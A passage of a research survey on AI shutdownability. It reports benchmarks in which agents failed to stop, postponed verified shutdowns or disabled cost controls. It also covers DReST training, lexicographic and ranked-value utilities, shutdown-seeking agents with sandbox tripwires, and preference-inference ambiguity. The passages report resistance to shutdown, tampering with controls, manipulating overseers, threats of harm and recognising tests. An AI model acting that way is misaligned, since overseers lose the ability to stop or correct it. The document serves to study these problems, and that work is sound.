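Seven models received each of the six requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests in all. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, and in 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, where they work through a command line. On SWE-chat, a set of developers' real sessions with coding agents, they failed in 1.4 percent. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified but 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, so a model's compliance in one kind of work does not reliably predict its compliance in another.

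The signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without it, and then hid fake shutdown requests, which an agent should ignore, in files and query results that the agent read while working.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
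| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real shutdown requests when it had no way to verify them, but it also ignored all but one of the fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same benchmark, stopped for almost anyone who asked. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore caution about strangers' instructions, which developers want their agents to have.

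Caution does not explain all of the failures, because 61 percent of those on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that it was valid. These cases made up less than 1 percent of all SWE-chat tests. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In other cases, a model responded to the request by hurrying. After the budget warning, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most failures on both benchmarks, the model issued its next command without refusing the request.

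Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied the agent's incentives instead of the request. They built seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Two involve shutdown. In one, the agent has to save the results of a machine-learning run before a cost-control system ends the run, and the shortcut is to disable the controls. In the other, the agent has to finish an analysis before its virtual machine goes out of service, and the shortcut is to tamper with the schedule. Shortcuts in the remaining tasks include taking credits from another team's budget.

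Each task came in eight versions that changed one thing at a time, and ten models ran each version three times. They took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. This figure covers all seven tasks and includes versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it isn't a rate of shutdown resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, while two Gemini models took two thirds of them.

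The differences between versions are more informative than the total. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. In versions that permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate at which models took it by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the model that the task was critical made no difference. In most of the cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed by reading the record, the model had tried the official procedure first.

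Models that break rules mainly when this helps them finish a task behave roughly as one would expect from the theorems. But an agent that weighed the value of its task against the breach of policy should also have taken more shortcuts when the task mattered more, and these models did not. The effect of blocking the official route also partly reflects ability, because in that version the model had to find and operate the shortcut.

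### What a rate of resistance says about preferences

In Thornley's behavioral sense, an agent prefers one option to another only if it would always choose the first over the second. By that standard, a model that disables its shutdown script in 90 percent of identical runs has no preference between continuing to run and stopping, even though it can't be relied on to shut down. Language models usually choose with some randomness, so the definition doesn't fit them well.

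Rates that combine many situations are even harder to interpret. Qwen's 11.7 percent could come from a model that always resists in about one situation in nine, or from one that resists about one time in nine in every situation. Only the first model has the kind of preference that the theorems are about. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat the same situation many times. If the choices vary, the tester could tell indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better, for example by leaving less of the task unfinished.

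An agent whose behavior changes with its instructions can still have stable preferences, because the trajectories it ranks include what people have said to it. A model can have one consistent ranking, like Thorstad's dog, even if it disables the script when nobody has mentioned shutdown and leaves it alone when somebody has. But a tester who has seen only a few wordings can't predict how the model will rank trajectories under a new one.

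Low rates also don't rule out dangerous agents. *ShutdownMod* covers only goals that the model receives in its context, so it is weak evidence about an agent that picked up an unintended goal in training. Such an agent might comply with every request that doesn't threaten that goal. It might also recognize the test. When Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation, the transcripts based on benchmarks scored above 0.9 out of 1. The transcripts based on developers' sessions are better evidence because they scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts from real use. But the tested models may notice clues that the judges missed.

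### A reward for varying the length of a run

Ordinary training can produce resistance even in very small agents. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 experiment by Leike and colleagues in a grid world, a simple maze of squares. An agent trained with A2C learned to resist shutdown. One trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. A2C is a policy-gradient method. Such methods adjust an agent's choices directly, and developers also use them on language models. Thornley and colleagues say that safe interruptibility doesn't work with these methods, so they looked for a reward that would work with them.

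They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same maze many times in a row, and gets less reward for a run if it has already chosen that length too often. For collecting a coin of value c on the i-th run, it receives

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The rest of the formula is the discount. N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. If the agent had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times so far, so the exponent measures how much it has overused this one.

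Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coins. The agent earns 1 on its first run. On the second run, it earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if it chooses the same length again, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, if it switches. An agent that never switched would earn less than 0.04 on its 64th run.

If the agent could remember its earlier choices, its best plan would be to alternate between short and long runs, earning 1 and 1.05 in turn. On any given run it would then be certain to pick a particular length, which is a preference in Thornley's sense. Thornley and colleagues therefore show the agent its position, the remaining coins and whether the button that delays shutdown is still there, but nothing about previous runs. Since it can't tell one run from another, it can't alternate, and it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as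 it can in a run of that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that earns the highest expected reward over a series of two or more runs behaves this way.

They measure the two halves of this behavior separately. Write P(l) for the probability that the agent's run has length l, and E(C | l) for the value of the coins it can expect to collect in a run of that length, with later coins counting slightly less. Then

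Usefulness = Σ P(l) · E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l).

The maximum in the first formula is over all possible policies, so Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how random that choice is. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each half the time.

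In one of the mazes, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 3 has a Usefulness of 1 and a Neutrality of 0. An agent that presses it half the time and always takes the best coin scores 1 on both. Pressing it 90 percent of the time would give a Neutrality of 0.47.

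Thornley and colleagues trained agents in this maze and eight others, with 2,048 series of 64 runs. The DReST agents became both Useful and Neutral, and they needed few extra runs to learn to collect coins compared with agents rewarded only for coins. But the agents were of the simplest kind, which store a separate set of probabilities for each situation, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to a new maze. The study therefore tested whether the reward works as designed, but not whether neutrality generalizes.

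### New mazes and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) studied generalization using neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one maze to another. They trained agents with two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, and tested them in new mazes.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
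| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues report unexpected gains in Usefulness of 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C (17 by the averages in the table). The ordinary agents did better in the mazes they had trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting those mazes too closely. If so, other ways of adding randomness to training might help as much.

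Usefulness compares each run only with others of the same length, so a higher score doesn't mean more coins in total. It leaves out whatever an agent loses by often choosing a short run, which is the loss Thorstad objects to. The Neutrality scores are also well short of complete neutrality. With two lengths, an agent that chose one of them 79 percent of the time would score about 0.74.

The same reward can train a language model. In the first version of the study, Cullen and colleagues described mazes in words to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. On 1,000 test questions, the trained model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times. When offered the chance to influence a human overseer, which would make a long run more likely, a model trained with an ordinary reward took it in 91 percent of cases and the DReST model took it in 47 percent.

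A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaces the mazes with office work and uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A training question might describe a policy memo marked out of 10. The model can keep the normal shutdown time and write a memo worth 7 or 6, or request more time and write one worth 10 or 8. DReST rewards it for choosing at random between the 7 and the 10. Before training, Qwen chose the options with more time with a probability of 0.995. After training, both models chose them with a probability close to 0.5 on new kinds of task, and almost never chose the lower-scoring memo for either shutdown time.

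The more important test is whether this carries over to Neutrality in Thornley's sense, which is about choices between lotteries. DReST doesn't train Neutrality directly. In one test question, a model writing a speech for a mayor can either leave its chances of shutdown alone or spend some of its time changing them and write a slightly worse speech.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Mark if early | Mark if late | Expected mark |
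|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes its expected score changes the chances, but a neutral model does not, because changing them would lose it a point at either length.

On 500 questions of this kind, Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 before DReST training to 0.30 after it. Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the likelier choice fell from 59 percent to 0.6 percent for Qwen and from 53 percent to zero for Llama. Extra randomness alone would have pulled the probabilities toward 0.5, but the averages ended up well below it. This supports Thornley's argument that an agent with no preference between run lengths will tend not to give anything up to change how likely each length is.

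However, Neutrality strictly requires the agent to leave the chances alone every time. A system that always took its most likely option would come close to that, but one that chose according to its probabilities would not, because a 0.30 chance of interfering on each of ten independent occasions gives a 97 percent chance of interfering at least once.

The two models also seem to have learned different things. As Thornley's theory predicts, the trained Qwen model favored influencing shutdown when doing so improved the work at both lengths, and was close to indifferent when it made no difference to the work. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases. It may have learned to avoid anything related to shutdown, in which case its lower figure is weaker evidence for the theory than Qwen's. That reluctance might be welcome in a deployed agent, but it would raise Thornley's earlier worry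 about how far a trained aversion extends.

### The distance to frontier agents

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are small models, and each test consisted of one multiple-choice question. The researchers measured the probability of each answer, so the models never had to carry out a plan. An agent in real use takes many steps, has to work out which of them affect its shutdown, and isn't given a list of consequences and their probabilities. Cullen and colleagues plan to move on to computer tasks such as those in Terminal-Bench.

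Thornley and colleagues suggest that companies could apply DReST to their existing training environments, as long as the results of the agent's actions are predictable. Developers would add obvious ways for the agent to change the length of its run, such as requesting more time. They would also need to estimate m, the best possible result at each length. This is easy in a maze but hard in open-ended work, although the researchers argue that a rough estimate is enough. Developers would also have to prevent the agent from telling repeated runs apart, so if it keeps notes from one task to the next, they would have to erase them between runs.

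DReST also requires many runs in each environment, 32 in these experiments. This didn't slow learning in the mazes, where the DReST agents overtook the ordinary ones within the first tenth of training. But Llama-3.2-3B took noticeably longer to reach full Usefulness with DReST than with an ordinary reward. It is unknown whether the extra training would be practical for a large model.

DReST might not help much with the failures in *ShutdownMod*, where the agent has to end its own session when a request arrives. DReST trains an agent not to give anything up to change when it shuts down, which is different from training it to stop work on command. A neutral agent could meet Thornley's second requirement by not interfering with the button, and still need either separate training to meet the first or a switch that works without its cooperation.

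Cullen and colleagues also suggest that robust neutrality may be as hard to train as robust alignment with what people want, which would make it a poor safeguard against failures of alignment. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train because it is a simple condition and trainers can directly observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other trained conditions hold up in unfamiliar situations. The tests should also vary the stakes, because a nearly neutral agent of the kind described earlier could pass up the half mark that interfering with shutdown gains in the mayor's speech, yet still resist shutdown for a large enough gain.

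## Shutdown as the highest priority or the only goal

A nearly neutral agent may still resist shutdown when it has enough to gain. One way to prevent this is to rank obedience above everything else the agent wants, so that no gain can outweigh it. Thorstad points out that an agent can have several final goals, and that whether it tries to preserve itself depends on what they are and how it weighs them. The coffee machine protects its off switch because making coffee is its only goal. A more radical change is to make shutdown the agent's only goal instead.

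### Scores in two parts

A *lexicographic* utility is a list of numbers that an agent compares in order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose the owner has told the coffee machine to shut down, and the machine gives each option one score for obedience and another for coffee.

| Option | Obedience | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Put the pot down safely, then shut down | 1 | 2 |
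| Shut down while pouring | 1 | 0 |
| Disable the switch and bring the coffee | 0 | 10 |
| Disable the switch and bring coffee for years | 0 | 10,000 |

The machine puts the pot down and shuts down. The first two options tie on obedience, so the machine chooses between them by coffee score. It won't choose either of the other two, however high their coffee scores are.

Ordinary numbers have the *Archimedean* property, which means enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any larger number. The machine's preferences are *non-Archimedean* because no amount of coffee is worth as much to it as one act of obedience.

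### Why a large bonus is not enough

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that shutdown needs a ranking of this kind. In their model, a person tells a robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot then chooses whether to shut down and what to do about its task. They set three conditions:

- If the person says "shut down", the robot never blocks the shutdown.
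- If the person says "stay on", the robot never causes a shutdown.
- Preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown. The instruction works like an emergency stop.

The third condition implies that the robot's utility is the sum of one term for being on or off and another for the task. If the first term always favors staying on, the robot will block some shutdowns, and if it always favors being off, the robot will cause some. The first term therefore has to depend on the person's instruction, for example by giving the robot a bonus for obeying it.

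The bonus must be larger than anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. But a robot that could complete three more tasks by evading shutdown might gain 30, and one with a hundred tasks ahead of it might gain 1,000. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 9 equals infinity plus 2, so an obedient robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad. A lexicographic utility solves both problems by scoring obedience and task performance separately.

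This argument assumes that the value of tasks can add up without limit. If designers capped the total at 1,000, a bonus of 1,001 would be enough to stop outright disobedience. But the robot would still accept a risk of almost 10 percent of failing to shut down when told to in exchange for a gain of 100 points, while a lexicographic robot would accept no such risk.

Benavoli and colleagues doubt that a robot could reliably learn this utility from examples of what people prefer. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the robot learns whichever preference is more common and applies it in every case. They recommend building in the obedience score and having the robot learn only the task score, but they don't settle how to do this in a real system. Current language models don't follow a strict ranking. In Palisade's experiments, most models were more likely to resist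 shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in a user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority.

The incomplete preferences in the paper's title are the person's, whereas POST requires the agent's preferences to be incomplete. Developers train language models partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, usually without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who values both accuracy and kindness may pick the accurate answer one day and the kind one the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such forced choices can make a fully rational person look error-prone. A robot that sees the person as error-prone and is certain what they want has no reason to let them overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people call two options incomparable and having the robot learn several utility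 functions instead of one. Their proposal
 applies only to the task score, and they assume that people make no mistakes about whether they want a shutdown.

### Five ranked values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five levels of priority instead of two. In its model, an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, and can also message the person. The example weights in this table satisfy Nayebi's conditions for a single round.

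| Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching off | 44 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 30 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if a chosen set of other goals is as achievable as before, otherwise −1 | 21 |
| Task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

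Nayebi calls this ranking lexicographic, but the assistant multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, so its utility is an ordinary number. The ranking holds because every score has a limit. Acting without approval loses 2 × 44 = 88 points. The most the assistant could gain is 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 20 for the task, or 85 in all, so it always waits. Nayebi uses similar comparisons to prove that it also tells the truth and keeps its impact low, and then does its task as well as it can. The proof doesn't require the person to be rational or to see everything the assistant sees.

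The result allows for small errors. With these weights, if the assistant's planning error plus four times its scoring error comes to 0.06 points, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has too much impact is at most 10 percent. But the limit on the scoring error has to hold in every situation, including those unlike anything in training. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting data that cover enough cases. Training an agent not to tamper with its switch has the same problem.

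Over many rounds, the finite weights run into the difficulty that Benavoli and colleagues describe, because future rewards add up. Nayebi's proof requires each safety margin (3, 3 and 1 in this example) to be larger than

2Mγ/(1 − γ).

Here M is a limit on how far one round's total score can be from zero. With these weights it is 127, because the lowest possible scores add up to −127. The discount factor, γ, is the value of a reward one round away relative to the same reward now. If γ is 0.9, the margins would have to exceed 2,286. Raising the weights also raises M, so it can make the margins large enough only if γ is below 1/3, or lower still if the assistant must also avoid smaller impacts. An agent with a γ of 1/3 values a reward five rounds away at less than half a percent of the same reward now, which makes it too impatient for most long projects. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests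 capping the rewards, but doesn't work out how this would affect the margins.

Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything. The assistant waits for approval, tells the truth and then acts, which is the worse option. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi needs the vigilance and caution conditions from Carey and Everitt.

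Successors are safe in this framework because Nayebi stipulates that every agent the assistant creates inherits the same five values. If an attacker might rewrite those values, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, because it could be applied to an agent built to misbehave exactly when a given program finishes running. Checking an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

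### Tiny chances

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot always succeeds in obeying if it chooses to. Its options therefore often tie on obedience, and it chooses between them by how well they accomplish the task. A real machine might mishear an instruction or have a faulty switch. If it ranks options first by the *probability* that it will obey, ties almost disappear.

Suppose the coffee machine is 99.9999 percent sure that it could shut down if its owner asked. Another hour of testing would raise this to 99.99991 percent. The machine keeps testing its switch, and if there is always another test to run, it never makes coffee. Soares and colleagues rejected obedience "at all costs" for this reason.

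In a related case from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot whose highest rule is "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier, since the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Such preparations make shutdown safer, but they don't give the coffee machine a reason to stop testing.

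The machine could treat small differences in the chance of obeying as ties, but then its preferences form cycles. Suppose it ignores differences of less than one percentage point and has three options: a 99 percent chance of obeying with one cup of coffee, 98.4 percent with two cups, and 97.8 percent with three. It prefers two cups to one and three cups to two, because the chances in each pair differ by only 0.6 points. But it prefers one cup to three, because those chances differ by 1.2 points.

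Nayebi's deference score largely avoids the problem by rewarding an action instead of a probability. The assistant either waits for approval or doesn't, so many of its options get the same score. The finite weights also prevent a negligible effect on the switch from outweighing the whole task, but they permit small sacrifices of safety. The weight on low impact has to exceed 20 if the assistant must avoid impacts as small as 1, and 2,000 if it must avoid impacts as small as 0.01.

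### Influencing the instruction

An agent that obeys every instruction can still influence which instruction it gets. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner will tell the coffee machine to shut down, and coffee is worth 10. If the machine obeys and doesn't try to influence the owner, it scores 1 for obedience and expects 5 for coffee. If it can persuade the owner, raising the chance that it is allowed to continue to 90 percent, it still scores 1 for obedience but expects 9 for coffee. It therefore manipulates the owner, however much weight it gives to obedience.

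This can't happen in Benavoli and colleagues' model, because the person gives the instruction before the robot acts. To prevent it elsewhere, designers would also have to make avoiding manipulation a top priority, which requires defining manipulation.

Nayebi uses truthfulness and low impact instead of a definition. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can still leave out something crucial, and the low-impact score is partly meant to deal with that. But if several messages pass both tests, the assistant picks the one with the highest expected task score, given how the person is likely to respond. If the task score is wrong, the assistant could select the true facts most likely to win approval for a bad plan. Whether the low-impact score rules this out depends on which other goals the designers included in it.

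### An agent that wants only to be off

Soares and colleagues treated shutdown-seeking as a failure caused by setting the reward for shutdown too high. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose deliberately building an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the agent has done enough work. The agent does the work because that is its easiest route to shutdown.

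If the designers are worried about hacking, for instance, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by a cryptographic code and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. An agent that can't crack the code does the tasks to reach the button, but one that learns to crack it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using that ability to cause harm.

The goal therefore also serves as a *tripwire*, a mechanism that reacts when an AI gains a dangerous ability. An agent usually has reason to avoid setting off a tripwire, but this goal gives it a reason to set one off. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had suggested that such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They warned that the agent would itself be a safety risk.

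Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use below some threshold, and trainers could reward an agent for pressing a button. Shutdown is also a goal that an agent can finish, because an agent that has shut down can't do anything further. By contrast, an agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might be 99.999 percent sure that it has done so and still use more resources to make certain.

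Before shutting down, however, the agent might try to make sure that the attempt will succeed and that nobody will switch it back on. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent that tried to disempower people first would risk being stopped, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. This reply is convincing if the agent can reach the button, but less so if people are the main obstacle.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) combines the two approaches by making shutdown the primary goal and a useful task the secondary one. The agent sits inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button is just outside it. Any dangerous ability should be enough to get the agent out of the inner sandbox. For example, visiting a certain website could open it, so an agent that gained free access to the internet could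 immediately shut itself down.

Conitzer recognizes that the agent might spend all its time trying to escape, but expects that designers can make it optimal to give up after a short while. If shutdown strictly outranks the task, giving up is optimal only when further attempts have no chance of helping. Puzzles that an agent either solves right away or never solves would help here, though Conitzer recommends them for a different reason. Another solution is to promise the agent a shutdown in return for good work, as Goldstein and Robinson do, so that the task serves the primary goal.

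Conitzer also sketches a proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

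The last assumption is doubtful for companies in competition with one another, which might just strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

The definition of shutdown matters a great deal when shutdown is an agent's only goal. If the agent learns to care about pressing the button, it may disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. If it cares about being off, it may choose a destructive way to turn itself off. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent that regards its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they are all off.

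### Threats

People usually switch off a machine that is doing harm, which gives a shutdown-seeking agent a reason to do harm. Suppose honest work gives it a 95 percent chance of being off by evening, and threatening to erase a hospital's records gives it a 99 percent chance. The agent makes the threat because it has no other goal that counts against doing so. If people shut the agent down whenever it makes a threat, they are safer but get no work from it.

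Goldstein and Robinson answer that this is a problem with the agent's environment, which designers can fix. If an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, people shut it down and change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving than by working. One method is a "slow shutdown", which first cuts the agent's computing power to a level too low for further manipulation but leaves it running. They add that the objection would be decisive only if nobody could design a suitable environment. Developers could also use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods, and then deploy agents with other goals, but those agents would lack the tripwire.

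This is a good answer for disturbing pictures, but a weaker one for a capable agent whose first successful threat involves irreversible harm, since the designers may not get to try again. A slow shutdown also deters only an agent that wants to be off soon, not one that is content to be off eventually.

Another danger is that a shutdown-seeking agent could build unsafe subagents. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make safe ones, because it would face the same risks as human designers and could give its subagents the same goal. But the agent cares only about its own shutdown, so it has no reason to care what a subagent does after that.

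### What each reply gives up

The lexicographic reply gives up the Archimedean property, but Thornley's theorems never assume it. The robot escapes the First Theorem because it cares whether it has blocked a shutdown after an instruction, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The ranking makes this aversion outweigh any competing incentive, but doesn't extend it to every form of manipulation. The reply therefore depends on a correct definition of obedience and on some way to stop tiny probabilities of disobedience from always taking precedence over the task. Nayebi's version keeps ordinary numerical utilities and depends instead on limited rewards and accurate scores.

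A shutdown-seeking agent can satisfy every condition of the First Theorem and, as the theorem predicts, will try to cause its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson drop the requirement that an agent not do this. Their proposal needs obstacles that prevent the agent from shutting itself down until it becomes dangerous, and then fail. It also needs an environment in which useful work is always a better route to shutdown than a threat.

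## Why behavior alone does not reveal preferences

The proposals so far mostly change how an agent treats its shutdown button and leave its other goals unchanged. The alternative is an agent that uses people's behavior to infer what they want, including when they want it switched off.

Economists and computer scientists already infer preferences from behavior by assuming that people choose well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods of both fields. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. So inference from behavior can work well when people are good at what they are doing, though some ambiguity remains even then.

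### What a rational agent leaves unclear

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 and showed that many reward functions can fit the same optimal behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless causes of this ambiguity from the serious one. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as counting money in cents instead of dollars changes nothing. A reward function that gives every state the same reward also fits any behavior, because an agent that cares about nothing might do anything. No experiment can rule out such a function, but an observer who assumes that the agent wants something can ignore it.

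The serious cause is that the agent may not have faced the choices that would reveal its preferences. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, on the way. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, it likes both, and the distances show roughly how much it likes each.

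An observer who could design any environment could measure every reward as precisely as they liked. They would first offer the agent choices between pairs of states to find its best and worst states. For every other state, they would then offer a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best state, the state being tested has a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each experiment can test all the states at once and halve the range of possible values for each, so the observer needs only a few experiments.

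More data from a single environment is no substitute. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited data from one environment can't distinguish a reward function r(s, a) from

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)].

Here Φ is any bounded function of the state, β is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. In each state, the extra terms subtract β · E[Φ(s′)] from the agent's reward. In the next state, they add Φ(s′), which on average cancels that subtraction after discounting. Over a whole run, only the Φ of the starting state is left, and the agent can't affect it, so its choices stay the same. In a different environment, the same states lead to different successors, so the extra terms may no longer cancel.

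All this assumes that the agent chooses optimally, or nearly so. If the agent may be making mistakes, there is a further ambiguity, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that observing the agent in more environments need not reduce it.

### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the person's whole policy π, so the only task left is to split it into a planner p and a reward function R, with p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it is given, which proves the theorem.

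The nightly cake eater's behavior is therefore compatible with wanting cake, wanting to lose weight, or wanting above all to learn Portuguese. In the last case, the planner turns a desire to learn Portuguese into eating cake. This is psychologically absurd, but the behavior doesn't rule it out. Watching the person in new situations wouldn't help, because that only extends the policy, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce the extended policy too.

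The conclusion about what the person wants therefore depends on what the observer assumed about the planner. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the person likes or dislikes cake. The observer also assumes a 90 percent chance that the person acts on their preferences and a 10 percent chance that they act against them. On learning that the person eats cake every night, the observer calculates the probability that they like it as

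(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

An observer who assumed 10 and 90 percent would get 0.1. Each observer gets back the figure they assumed, and watching the person eat cake on a thousand more nights would not bring their estimates closer together.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. To see how odd they are, suppose the cake eater also leaves their keys at home every Monday.

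| Planner | Reward for what the person does | Reward for anything else | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | The person wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | The person wants the cake, and wants to forget the keys |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | The person is wrong about the cake, the keys and everything else |

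All three predict the person's behavior perfectly. But a helper that believed the first would have no reason to do anything. One that believed the second would make sure the keys stayed at home on Mondays, and one that believed the third would try to stop the person from doing anything they normally do.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to say when somebody has tampered with a person's preferences. Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. Three descriptions fit everything the agent does. It may have wanted to press the first button all along, and the switch overrode its wishes, as forced brain surgery might. It may always have wanted to press the second, and the switch freed it to do so, as a person might be freed from a tiresome social obligation. Or the switch may have changed what it enjoys.

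A machine that is uncertain which description applies to people can have an incentive to manipulate them. Suppose it can either leave a person alone, which scores 10 by their present wishes, or give them a new desire that is very easy to satisfy. The person's life would then score 9.5 by their old wishes and 100 by the new one. If the machine assigns a 1 percent probability to the new desire being the one that counts, changing the person has an expected score of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4. This is higher than 10, so the machine changes them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a small probability.

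### What a wrong guess can cost

The ambiguity would matter less if a helper could act acceptably whatever the person wanted. Suppose a helper either restocks the cake or keeps it out of the house, and its choice is worth +1 if it suits the person and −1 if it doesn't. The helper's regret is the best value it could have achieved minus the value it did achieve.

| Helper's choice | Value if the person wants cake | Value if the person wants to avoid it | Largest possible regret |
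|---|---|---|---|
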